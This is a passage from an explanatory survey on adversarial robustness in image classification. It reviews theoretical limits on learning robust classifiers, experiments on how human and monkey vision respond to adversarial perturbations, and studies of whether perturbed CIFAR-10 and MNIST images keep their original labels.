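The two results are compatible because the number of examples needed depends on how many rules are possible. Prach and Lampert allow every rule, so log|F| is exponential in d. Bubeck and colleagues also apply their argument to classes that a generator network can imitate closely. The number of examples needed is then roughly proportional to the generator's number of weights times its number of layers, and does not grow exponentially with the number of pixels. However, testing every candidate rule can take exponential time.

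### Networks that are too small

Li and colleagues studied how large a ReLU network must be to classify two separated classes robustly. For N images with d values each, on the order of N·d parameters are enough, up to logarithmic factors, if the attack radius is less than a quarter of the distance between the classes. The CIFAR-10 training set meets this condition, and its N·d is 154 million, about half the size of the largest network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained. The true requirement could be far smaller, because Li and colleagues' lower bound is of order √(N·d), or about 12,000. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) gives tighter bounds for finite sets. It measures difficulty by the ratio of the attack radius to half the smallest ℓ2 distance between differently labelled points. This ratio is about 0.35 for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

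Classifying every possible image of two classes is much harder. Li and colleagues first show that some pairs of separated classes require an exponentially large network even without an attacker. Ordinary networks classify photographs well, so photographs must have more structure than separation alone. They therefore also assume that a linear classifier separates the classes perfectly, and prove that robustness can still require an exponentially large network.

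Their construction resembles the one in "No Free Robustness":

1. Place points on a grid in the first d − 1 features, with neighbouring points at least 2ε apart.
2. Give every grid point an arbitrary label.
3. Set the last feature slightly above 1/2 for one label and slightly below 1/2 for the other.

The classes are 2ε apart because different grid points are 2ε apart. A linear classifier needs only the last feature and is easy to learn from a moderate number of examples. But an attacker can set that feature to exactly 1/2, so a robust network must reproduce the labels on the grid. A grid with four points along each of two axes has 16 points and 65,536 possible labelings. As d increases, the number of possible labelings grows far faster than the maximum number that networks with a given number of parameters can produce. So for some labelings, every network of less than exponential size misclassifies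 a constant share of the points under attack. In the proof sketch, this share is about 10% if the points are equally common.

The minimum size is of order (2ε)^(−(d−1)/6). With CIFAR-10's values, 2ε = 0.212 and d = 3,072, this is about 10³⁴⁵ parameters, again without the constant. The bound also holds for other kinds of model if the variety of labelings they can produce grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters. The bound assumes that no part of the grid is very rare in the data, since a network could otherwise ignore the rare points with little increase in error.

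Prach and Lampert limit only the data, while Li and colleagues limit only the network. Both results depend on a label rule with no pattern and on a tiny feature that reveals the label.

### Searches that take too long

Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task in which a moderate number of examples is enough to determine a robust classifier, but finding it takes too long. They proved this for algorithms in the statistical query model. Such an algorithm chooses a function of the input and label and receives the function's approximate average over the whole distribution, never single examples. Gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, fits this description because it relies on averages over many examples.

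The classes in this task differ only in a few hidden directions. A simple example uses one variable that is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and another that is 0 with probability 2/3 and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and no skew, like a standard normal variable, but every value of one is at least 0.73 from every value of the other. Bubeck and colleagues use variables with more possible values, which match more moments of the normal distribution, and blur them slightly.

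They then choose a small set of hidden directions in a space with d axes. Along each hidden direction, one class follows the first list and the other class follows the second. In all other directions, both classes are the same Gaussian noise. Anyone who knows the hidden directions can tell the classes apart even under attack, because the differences add up over the directions. Without that knowledge, a learner gets nearly the same answer to almost every query as it would from pure noise. Each query rules out only a tiny share of the exponentially many possible sets of directions, so the learner needs exponentially many queries. About d examples would be enough for a learner with unlimited time.

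The last step adds a feature that is 0 for one class and a tiny constant for the other. A linear classifier can then learn the task when there is no attacker, but an attacker can erase the feature. The blur makes the classes overlap slightly, so even the robust classifier makes mistakes, though very rarely.

The statistical query model does not cover some algorithms, such as nearest-neighbour classification, which uses individual examples. Bubeck and colleagues expect this method to fail as well, because the distances from an input to examples of either class have very similar distributions, but they did not prove that it does.

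Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, removed the restriction by relying on a cryptographic assumption. A pseudo-random generator turns a short random string of bits into a longer one that no fast program can distinguish from a truly random string. Suppose one class consists of truly random strings of 1,000 bits, and the other of the outputs of a generator that starts from 500 bits. There are at most 2⁵⁰⁰ outputs among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, so fewer than one random string in a billion differs from some output in 100 places or fewer. Strings that differ in more than 100 places are more than 10 apart in ℓ2 distance, so a classifier that is robust to changes of up to 5 exists. A change of 5 is very large, since a typical string has an ℓ2 norm of about 22. But no fast program can tell the two classes apart, even when the strings are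 unaltered.

In the full version, the generator has a secret key, the two prime factors of a large number. A fast program that has the key can classify robustly. Without the key, no polynomial-time learning method does much better than chance on every such task, unless a standard assumption in number theory is false. The number of examples needed to determine the key grows only in proportion to the key's length. As before, adding a tiny feature that reveals the label makes the task easy when there is no attacker.

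Bubeck and colleagues gave four explanations for vulnerable classifiers, and this work also adds the case where a robust classifier exists but nobody can compute its answers efficiently. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still treats computational hardness as an obstacle to robustness separate from network size, optimisation and the amount of data.

### Methods that converge to a robust classifier

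Some simple methods do find the robust classifier when the classes are separated and the number of examples grows without limit. In *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri call a method r-consistent if its robust accuracy at every radius below r approaches the best possible robust accuracy at radius r. They proved that nearest-neighbour classifiers are r-consistent when the classes are separated. The same holds for kernel classifiers, which let all training examples vote, if the weights of the votes fall fast enough with distance.

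A classifier can reach perfect clean accuracy with unlimited training data and still not be robust. Suppose positive examples are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 0.25 and negative examples evenly over the interval from 0.5 to 1. A histogram classifier divides the line into cells and gives each cell the majority label of its examples. The cell from 0.25 to 0.5 never contains an example, so it gets the default label, which is negative. An attacker with a radius of 0.1 can push every positive input above 0.15 into this cell, and more training data doesn't fix this. The histogram's clean accuracy is perfect, but its robust accuracy is 80% if both classes are equally common.

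Their condition for r-consistency excludes this failure. It requires that, near a typical input, the total weight of training examples beyond any fixed distance shrink to zero for all altered versions of the input at once. For clean accuracy on separated classes, the weight only needs to shrink this way for the unaltered input.

On two interleaved half-moons in the plane, with a radius of 0.1, the nearest-neighbour classifier's robust accuracy approached 100% as the training set grew, while the histogram's approached 50%. When noise made the classes overlap, adversarial pruning first restored the separation. With pruning, nearest-neighbour and fast-decaying kernel classifiers provably converge to the r-optimal classifier for any distribution. In the noisy test, at radius 0.09, robust accuracy approached 80% for nearest neighbours and 70% for histograms.

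Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri conclude that the training algorithm is mostly responsible for adversarial examples in methods of this type. Their theorems do not give the number of training examples needed. Prach and Lampert give a number that is sufficient for the nearest-neighbour classifier. Fewer may be enough, but their number shows how slow convergence might be with thousands of features.

The number of examples needed to train a robust linear classifier depends on how far apart the classes are. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) compares two cases.

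- **A linear boundary with no room to spare.** If some linear classifier is perfectly robust at radius r but none is at a larger radius, any method can have an expected robust error of order d/n after n examples. An ordinary method that looks for the widest margin has a clean error of order 1/n on the same data, whatever d is. Many boundaries separate the classes, but only one is robust, and finding it takes examples close to the edges of the classes.
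- **A linear boundary with room to spare.** If the classes stay apart after every input has been moved by up to r in any direction, the robust error also falls like 1/n, without a factor of d. The constant depends on how wide the remaining gap is compared with the spread of the data.

Ignoring constants, reaching a robust error of 1% with 3,072 features takes about 300,000 examples in the first case. The method for the second case is an adversarial version of the perceptron. It attacks each training example in turn and, if the attack succeeds, adjusts the weights towards classifying the altered example correctly.

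A gap between classes does not guarantee such a linear boundary. In "No Free Robustness", the classes are 2 apart and the attack can be as small as 0.001, but the only feature a linear classifier can reliably use is the tiny one. The distances Yang and colleagues measured show that images from different classes are far apart, but they don't show that a linear boundary can separate the classes with a large margin.

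### Whether photographs resemble the constructed tasks

All the hard tasks combine a tiny feature that reveals the label with large features whose relation to the label is hard to find. Prach and Lampert see counterparts to both in CIFAR-10. The tiny feature's counterpart is a set of low-variance directions that only ordinary networks can use, and the large features' counterpart is a set of 16 high-variance directions that hardly help classify new images.

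In photographs, however, large features relate to labels differently than in the constructed task. In the constructed task with 22 large features, doubling the examples from 50,000 to 100,000 adds 0.6 points of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, each doubling added about 5 points to certified robust accuracy, and the directions between the 17th and the 512th helped robust networks classify new images. So the large-scale content of photographs, unlike an arbitrary rule φ, has patterns that carry over to new pictures. The robust networks were also trained with gradient descent, which would make little progress on the task with hidden directions.

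Classifying photographs could still be partly like these tasks, if simple patterns covered most images and the rest were close to arbitrary. The theorems cannot settle this, because they prove only that hard tasks exist. Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question for their thesis is whether a similar result holds for natural distributions, and they note that there is no consensus on what a natural distribution of images looks like. Li and colleagues conjecture that network size explains the poor robust accuracy on test images, but their theorem also proves only that hard tasks exist, and size was not what limited Prach and Lampert's networks.

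### What low intrinsic dimension changes

One reply to the exponential bounds is that photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixel values. The proof of Prach and Lampert's upper bound needs 37 examples for each box that the data occupy, not for every box in pixel space. If CIFAR-10 images occupied only as many boxes as a 20-dimensional cube with seven along each axis, the bound would fall from 10²⁵⁹⁸ images to about 3 × 10¹⁸, which is still far more than anyone could collect.

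Li and colleagues proved that the network size also depends mainly on the intrinsic dimension k if the data lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface. Their upper bound is exponential in k instead of d, up to a logarithmic factor, but it covers only attacks that keep the image on the surface, and ordinary pixel attacks can leave it. With CIFAR-10's values and k = 20, the upper bound is at least 10⁵⁷ parameters even without the logarithmic factor. Their lower bound is of order (2ε√(d/k))^(−k/2), which for CIFAR-10 exceeds 1 only if k is above about 138. It gives no useful minimum size for the estimated dimensions of 20 to 28, so the two bounds don't determine how large the network must be.

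A low-dimensional task can still be hard to learn. The "No Free Robustness" task for 50,000 examples has only 22 large features, close to the estimated intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 images. It is hard because φ can be any rule. If a learner knew that φ depended on only three of the 22 features, there would be about 394,000 possible rules, and by Bubeck and colleagues' formula roughly 1,300 examples would be enough for a robust error of 1%, ignoring constants.

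## Human vision as an existence proof

The theorem about separated classes yields a robust classifier for photographs only if the gaps measured between classes in the datasets also exist outside them. Human vision seems to avoid this problem, because people recognise pictures that no dataset contains. Prach and Lampert base their argument on the premises that people are accurate, since researchers use human answers as the correct labels, and robust, since small changes to a picture do not affect what people see in it.

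If a person were perfectly accurate and robust on all photographs, this would prove that the complete classes are separated, which distance measurements cannot do, because perfect robust accuracy implies separation.

Other researchers state the argument more cautiously. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, wrote that human vision would be an existence proof if we knew conclusively that the brain resists a certain class of adversarial examples. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* describes networks as nowhere near as robust as human vision, then adds the weaker claim that the changes that fool networks at least do not fool people. Much more evidence supports the weaker claim, but the existence proof depends on the stronger one.

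### How accurate people are

The premise that people classify images accurately is partly true by definition. If the correct label of a photograph is whatever people call it, people as a group cannot be wrong, although any one person can be.

The label uncertainty scores from CIFAR-10H give a rough estimate of individual human accuracy. An image's score is the share of annotators who reject the official label plus the largest share who choose any single wrong label. There are nine wrong labels, so the second share is at least a ninth of the first. The average score is below 0.1, so on average less than 9% of annotators reject the official label, and a single answer matches it more than 91% of the time. The annotators' most common answer is more accurate, because it can differ from the official label only on images that score 1 or more. Only about 2% of images score above 0.7, so the most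 common answer matches the official label on roughly 98% of images or more.

ImageNet is harder for people because it has 1,000 classes, some very specific. Elsayed and colleagues doubted that typical people could identify a "Chesapeake Bay retriever", and merged such classes into broad ones like "dog" for their experiment. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that networks have reached or exceeded human performance on ImageNet. Human vision is therefore most convincing as an existence proof for broad categories that everyone knows.

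The argument also requires a single classifier that is both accurate and robust. A vote among many people with plenty of time is more accurate than one person's glance, so evidence that the vote is accurate and the glance is robust would not be enough.

### Why human robustness is hard to measure

An attack program tests a network by computing the gradient, which measures how each pixel value affects the network's error, and then changing the pixel values to increase that error. Nobody can compute this gradient for a person, so the impression that people are robust comes mostly from showing them pictures that were optimised against networks.

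A classifier can resist changes designed for something else and still be highly vulnerable, as Elsayed and colleagues' control condition shows. They used a group of ten networks to compute perturbations of 32/255, then added them to photographs either upright or flipped upside down. On two other networks, the upright perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, but the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers. Those networks would have seemed almost perfectly robust if they had been tested only with flipped perturbations.

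Elsayed and colleagues considered two explanations for why people with unlimited time seem to resist adversarial images. The brain may be fundamentally more robust, perhaps because it has feedback connections that these networks lack. Or people may be just as vulnerable, but to changes that attacks on these networks do not find.

### Brief glimpses and forced choices

Elsayed and colleagues tried to make attacks that also work on people. They gave each of the ten networks an initial layer that blurs the image as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. Then they showed 38 people images for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by high-contrast noise patterns, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as "cat" and "dog".

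Most participants made more mistakes on the perturbed images than on the originals: 29 of 35 for cats and dogs, 19 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 21 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. The flipped perturbations caused fewer mistakes, so the effect was not just a loss of picture quality. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment and estimates that the perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control.

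Elsayed and colleagues also removed the correct answer from the choices. For example, they perturbed a photograph of an airplane towards "dog" by 40/255 and asked whether it showed a cat or a dog. People chose the target class significantly more than half the time in all three groups of images. The perturbations therefore contain some information about the target class that people can use.

Elsayed and colleagues report that the perturbations generally did not change the answers of viewers without a time limit. Veerabadran and colleagues tested this with images of cats and dogs and found an error rate of 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% with its flipped version. They note that the perturbation may only have hidden useful parts of the picture. Either way, people with unlimited time made some errors at this radius.

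Their other experiments used much smaller changes, from 2/255 to 16/255. People saw two perturbed copies of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked. In one experiment with 389 participants, one copy might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", while the photograph showed neither. Participants were asked which copy looked more like a cat. At 2/255 they gave the answer the perturbation favoured 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that had not been used to make the images. The bias was small but statistically reliable, and it grew with the size of the change.

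This bias does not lower robust accuracy. People made relatively few errors, even at 16/255, when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single perturbed images. Similarly, a small change to an image can alter the scores of the classifier in the separation theorem without changing which class scores highest. Such shifts show up when people compare two copies of one photograph, because the obvious content is the same in both.

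### Images made with robust networks

The attacks became much more effective when researchers made them with adversarially trained networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed 119 people photographs from nine animal categories for 200 milliseconds each, without a noise pattern afterwards. The pictures had 224 by 224 color pixels (150,528 values), and the attack could change them by an ℓ2 distance of up to 30. Random changes of this size do not disrupt how people categorize the pictures. The ℓ2 distance between two ImageNet pictures is typically about 130.

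Perturbations generated with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers, as in earlier studies. But when the perturbations came from a network adversarially trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Blending in a photograph of the target category within the same perturbation limit had no such effect. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect did not depend on very brief viewing.

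Human robust accuracy at this radius is thus about 10% or less under these viewing conditions. People still did better than the robust network, because disrupting their answers as often took a change about twice as large. Their true advantage could be smaller, because the attack was designed using networks of the same type as the tested network and had to transfer to people.

These results also show why the earlier images were weak evidence of human robustness. With the same photographs and the same limit on changes, the same people seemed almost immune to one attack and failed under another. Even the stronger attack may miss some weaknesses, since robust networks do not process images quite as people do.

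Reznik and colleagues measured this difference using four ImageNet networks adversarially trained at 4/255. They used an image generator to find pictures that two of the networks classified differently. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for a total of 1,008 such pictures. Each network predicted a person's choice only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of other people predicted it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

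The figures are near 50% partly because of the design. Whenever two networks disagree and a person must choose one of their answers, exactly one network matches that person's choice, so the average over the networks has to be about 50%. Still, none of the four networks was much closer to people than the others. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

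Researchers had already disagreed about how similarly ordinary networks and people see adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people can anticipate the labels that networks give to many kinds of adversarial image, including ones that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that agreement was weak and fell almost to chance when the experiments controlled for the choice of images and answer options. Neither result measures human robustness, because a person can guess what label a machine will give without being fooled.

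### Attacks on neurons in monkeys

Researchers can attack monkey vision more directly, because they can record from a monkey's brain and use the recordings to improve the attack. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that is important for recognising objects. They fitted a network to the recorded responses, used it to compute perturbations, showed the monkey the perturbed images, and refitted the network on the new data. The perturbations became steadily more effective over six days, and at an ℓ2 size of 1, their effect grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

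The researchers measured sensitivity as the largest change in a site's response divided by the usual variation of its responses to unmodified pictures. By this measure, the sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. The monkey's measured sensitivity is a lower bound, because a better model of its neurons could reveal more damaging changes.

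Very small changes had an effect. In a separate test, 50 people judged whether a picture had been changed by an ℓ2 distance of 1 and were right 51% of the time, about as often as by guessing. An average change of 4.0 made a site respond to a picture from its least preferred category as strongly as it normally did to its most preferred one. At a change of 10, the average response was 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the most preferred category.

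In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues extended this to chosen patterns of activity across several sites. In experiments on three monkeys, they typically shifted the activity in the intended direction by 2.7 times its normal variation, with much smaller side effects. The changes to the images appeared nearly imperceptible. They also showed sequences of crops from one scene, each for about 180 milliseconds, to imitate eye movements around a picture. The effect persisted, although each crop had its own perturbation.

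Neither experiment tested whether the monkeys misidentified anything. Guo and colleagues suggest that sensitive neurons could coexist with apparently robust vision because recognition may be less robust than people think, or because the brain may correct the errors by combining many neurons or at a later stage. They propose running the same kind of iterative attack on people's answers. That would come much closer to measuring human robust accuracy than testing people on adversarial images made for networks.

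### Whether the changes are too large to matter

A defender of the human argument can reply that these changes are larger than those in the usual benchmarks. The table compares their sizes in steps of 1/255. For ℓ2 attacks, it gives the root-mean-square change per pixel value when the attacker uses the whole allowance. For ℓ∞ attacks, it gives the largest change to any pixel value.

| Experiment | Size of change | Viewing time | Measured effect |
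|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 32 | 63–71 ms | 4 to 9 points more errors than the control |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | 2 | unlimited | 52% choose the copy that the attack favours |
| Guo and colleagues | 0.7 to 6.6 | 100 ms | neurons respond differently |
| Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo | 20 | 200 ms | about 90% of answers leave the original category |

The two experiments that changed people's category answers used perturbations 2.5 and 4 times the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255. Below that radius, the table lists only a slight bias in forced choices and altered neural responses. Human vision could therefore be robust at 8/255 even though it failed in both experiments with larger perturbations.

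The comparison with Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo is also loose because an ℓ2 limit lets the attacker concentrate the change. A distance of 30 allows a change of 20/255 to every value in the image, or a change of half the full range to every value in a patch of 34 by 34 pixels. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 rules out such large changes to a small patch. Guo and colleagues point out that an attacker with an ℓ2 allowance above 20 can fool people by pasting a small object into the picture.

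Higher resolution is a weaker defence of human robustness. The experiments used pictures with about 50 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, which gives an attacker more room to draw fine detail. But a larger picture also gives the viewer more evidence about the original object, so higher resolution could raise or lower robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people are right about 90% of the time on CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255, so small pictures do not guarantee perfect human robustness either.

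Short viewing times explain some of the effects but not all. They probably matter a great deal for images made with ordinary networks, where people usually recover when given more time. For images made with robust networks, viewing time hardly mattered between 100 and 800 milliseconds, though even 800 milliseconds is much less time than an annotator can take.

### A viewer whose answers vary

Robust accuracy is defined for a classifier that gives each picture one fixed answer. A person may answer differently on a second look, because neurons are noisy and the eyes land on different parts of the picture. The eye also sees fine detail only near the centre of gaze, so what reaches the brain depends on viewing distance and eye movements as well as pixel values.

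Noise may help make vision robust. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that adding random variation like that of biological neurons makes networks less vulnerable to attack. The noise makes the internal responses to clean and attacked inputs overlap. It also creates a trade-off between robustness and accuracy on clean inputs, so noise in vision does not by itself guarantee both.

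One can still turn a noisy classifier into a fixed one by taking the answer it gives most often. Prach and Lampert describe a computer version, randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of a picture with different random noise and takes a majority vote. If the noise in each pixel value has standard deviation σ and the two most common answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, no change smaller than

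(σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

in ℓ2 distance can change the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 1/8, p₁ = 99% and p₂ = 1%, this radius is 0.29, twice the usual 36/255. The formula does not apply to people, whose noise arises in the brain rather than in the pixels. But it shows that a variable viewer is no obstacle to the existence of a fixed, robust classifier.

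### What human success would say about learning

If people really are robust at the usual radius, human vision would show that a robust classifier exists and also limit the resources it needs. A brain of limited size recognises a photograph in a fraction of a second, so robust recognition would require neither an exponentially large classifier nor an impractically long calculation, at least for a system the size of a brain. Network size and computation time would then be smaller obstacles for photographs than the worst-case theorems allow them to be.

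A robust classifier can exist even when no method can learn it from the sample, as in the "No Free Robustness" tasks of Prach and Lampert.

People also learn from very different data. Veerabadran and colleagues list several differences that may explain why networks are more easily fooled:

- People see a much richer environment than even millions of training pictures provide.
- They use vision for many purposes besides naming objects.
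- Networks typically represent the three-dimensional structure of a scene only implicitly, if at all.
- The visual cortex has many recurrent connections, which send signals back or sideways, while common vision networks pass signals only forwards.

They cite studies that improved robustness by changing networks or their training in each of these respects. A person who correctly labels an attacked CIFAR-10 picture of a horse has seen horses, or at least other animals, move and turn in different light. The 5,000 small still pictures of horses in the training set may not contain enough information to learn the same rule.

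## Whether perturbed images keep their original label

Benchmarks such as RobustBench compute robust accuracy by comparing a classifier's answer for an attacked image with the original image's label. This is fair only if every image within ε of the original still shows the same thing. If an allowed change turned a photograph of a horse into a convincing picture of a dog, the benchmark would count the answer "dog" as an error, even though people would agree with it.

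Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, stated the assumption formally. They write O(x) for the label that people would give to a picture x, with a separate value for pictures that people cannot label. In this notation, the benchmark requires for an image x with label y that

g(x′) = y for all x′ within distance ε of x,

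whereas a classifier that sees what people see satisfies

g(x′) = O(x′) for all x′ within distance ε of x that people can label.

The two requirements coincide if people still give the label y to every such x′. If they don't, there can also be what Tramèr and colleagues call invariance-based adversarial examples, where people's label changes but the classifier's doesn't. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, had already reported that training networks to resist ordinary attacks can make them more vulnerable to these.

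### Why distances in a dataset cannot test the assumption

Yang and colleagues measured distances only between images in a dataset. A perturbed image is not in the dataset, so these distances don't show how people would label it. For a given image of a horse, the closest image that people would label "dog" may be an altered copy of the horse image.

Collecting more images from the same source would not show whether perturbed images keep their label, because people can label many pictures that the source never produces. MNIST digits, for example, are centred, straightened and nearly black and white. Tramèr and colleagues note that even an infinitely large MNIST might not contain their altered digits.

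In the earlier one-dimensional example, class A is the interval from 0 to 1 and class B the interval from 3 to 4, so the classifier in the theorem changes its label at 2. Suppose that people call every number up to 1.3 "A" and every larger number "B". At ε = 0.9 the classifier has 100% robust accuracy, yet an attacker can move the point 1 to 1.9, which the classifier still labels "A" and people label "B". The complete classes are 2 apart, but the assumption that perturbed points keep their original label fails at every radius above 0.3.

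### Digits that change meaning

Tramèr and colleagues tested on MNIST whether perturbed images keep their original label. To alter an image, their program took a training image of a different digit and rotated, shifted, sheared and resized it to match the original as closely as possible. It then moved each pixel of the original towards this target by at most ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 randomly chosen digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

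Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on the same new label.

| Digits | Altered by the program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3 | 21% relabelled | 26% relabelled |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4 | 37% relabelled | 88% relabelled |

All viewers gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

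The MNIST training set has no conflicting pairs at radius 0.3, so some classifier has perfect robust accuracy on it at that radius. But a classifier that always agreed with people could reach only about 79% accuracy on the digits that the program altered, give or take 8 points for a sample of 100. Yang and colleagues used a radius of 0.1 for MNIST, at which perturbations are much less likely to change which digit people see. Tramèr and colleagues did not test for such changes at that radius.

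They also examined a network with a mathematical proof that it still gives at least 87% of test digits their original label after any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered by 0.4, this network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the labels people now gave only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered digits, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the network gives the original label, even when people would now label the digit differently.

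Training for robustness made networks worse on these images. On digits altered at radius 0.3 that people had relabelled, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at that radius never did. Training at smaller radii reduced the problem, but even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary network on the altered digits.

A network can be accurate on test images and ignore changes of meaning if the dataset contains a regularity that people don't use. Tramèr and colleagues give the number of bright pixels as an example. In MNIST it helps to identify an 8, and a change of 0.4 hardly affects it because most pixels are almost fully black or white. They also constructed an artificial task, which works like this:

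1. The first feature is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign defines the true class.
2. The second feature is 1 or −1. In the collected data it matches the class 99% of the time, although in the world at large the two are nearly unrelated.
3. A classifier that uses only the second feature has 99% robust accuracy at ε = 0.99, since no such change can reverse the sign of a 1.
4. The same attacker can change the first feature from 0.5 to −0.49. The true class is now different, and the classifier's answer is not.

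Their explanation is that cleaning up a dataset strengthens accidental regularities like the second feature. Training on rotated and shifted digits, which weakens some of these regularities, brought networks closer to people's labels, but an ordinary network was still closer.

### The 2024 study of attacked CIFAR-10 images

A change of 0.3 is almost ten times the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, so the MNIST results do not show that labels change at that radius. Bartoldson and colleagues studied whether they do by attacking their best network with AutoAttack. The network still classified 7,371 of the 10,000 test images correctly, and the researchers asked people to label the other 2,629.

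The three participants were members of the research group who knew CIFAR-10 but had no extensive training for the task. They worked at home or in the office over several days, using a web application with batches of 100 images. For each attacked image, they chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. They also labelled the unaltered version of each image, so each participant gave 5,258 answers.

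The participants' accuracy was on average about 25 percentage points lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered ones, and each participant's fell by at least 21 points.

The researchers added GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images, as a fourth participant. It labelled 1,160 of the 2,629 attacked images (44%) correctly. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. One low-confidence correct answer was not enough, because it could be a lucky guess. This left 1,902 valid and 727 invalid images. GPT-4's correct label could make an image valid only if a person also labelled it correctly, so without GPT-4 the number of invalid images would be the same or higher.

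Bartoldson and colleagues call 39% of the invalid images deceptive, meaning that most of the people gave them the same wrong label as the network. In some of these, the attack had added features of a bird, deer or dog that the original lacked. The remaining invalid images were ambiguous and showed no clear object.

To estimate human accuracy on the whole attacked test set, the researchers assumed that people would label all 7,371 other images correctly. The last column below shows the average person's number of correct answers, calculated from the published percentages.

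| Attacked test images | Number | Correct, average person |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 7,371 | 7,371 (assumed) |
| Network wrong, image valid | 1,902 | about 1,574 |
| Network wrong, image invalid | 727 | about 101 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,046 |

This calculation gives an estimated accuracy of 90.46% for humans and 85.31% for GPT-4. Invalid images account for about 6.3 of the 9.5 points of human error, and mistakes on valid images account for about 3.3.

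### How far the estimate can be trusted

The 90.46% figure is probably too high as a measure of human robust accuracy. It counts people as correct on 7,371 images that nobody checked, and individual annotators make some mistakes even on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Bartoldson and colleagues also note that their figures do not show how people would do if the attack targeted them instead of the network.

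Other features of the study could lead it to underestimate human accuracy. Three colleagues labeling thousands of tiny images will sometimes be careless, and their average accuracy is lower than a majority vote's would be. Three participants are also too few to show how much people differ from each other.

Some of the 727 invalid images may have been unclear from the start because of how the images were selected. The network's clean accuracy is 93.68%, so it had mislabelled about 632 of the 2,629 images before any attack, and many of these are probably hard for people as well. The average person was right on about 64% of the attacked images, which implies about 89% on the unaltered versions.

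However, the researchers looked at only one attacked version of each image. The assumption that images keep their label fails for a test image if any change within the radius changes the class people see, and nobody searched for such changes to the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly. The true share of test images for which the assumption fails could be well above 7.3%.

### Other evidence at the usual radius

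Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, treated changes of 8/255 to CIFAR-10 images as safe. Judging from example images, they described these changes as imperceptible, and said that changes of 16/255 sometimes alter the label and changes of 32/255 often do. The 2024 study contradicts their judgement about 8/255 for attacks on very robust networks.

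Later work contains more examples but no comparable count. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) defends a method that combines the predictions of many layers of a network. An earlier attack on the method had restarted each round from the previous round's output, so its changes to the images grew to as much as 160/255. Fort kept the attack within 8/255 and found that some of the successful changes also misled people. He showed two of these images to a lecture audience with a short list of classes, and the audience made the same mistakes as the network, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. Because Fort invented the method and selected both images himself, they show that such changes exist but not how common they are.

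In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), some attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network made it classify boats as cars by adding shapes that look like wheels. This fits the finding that attacks on robust networks tend to add features of the other class, which attacks on ordinary networks rarely do.

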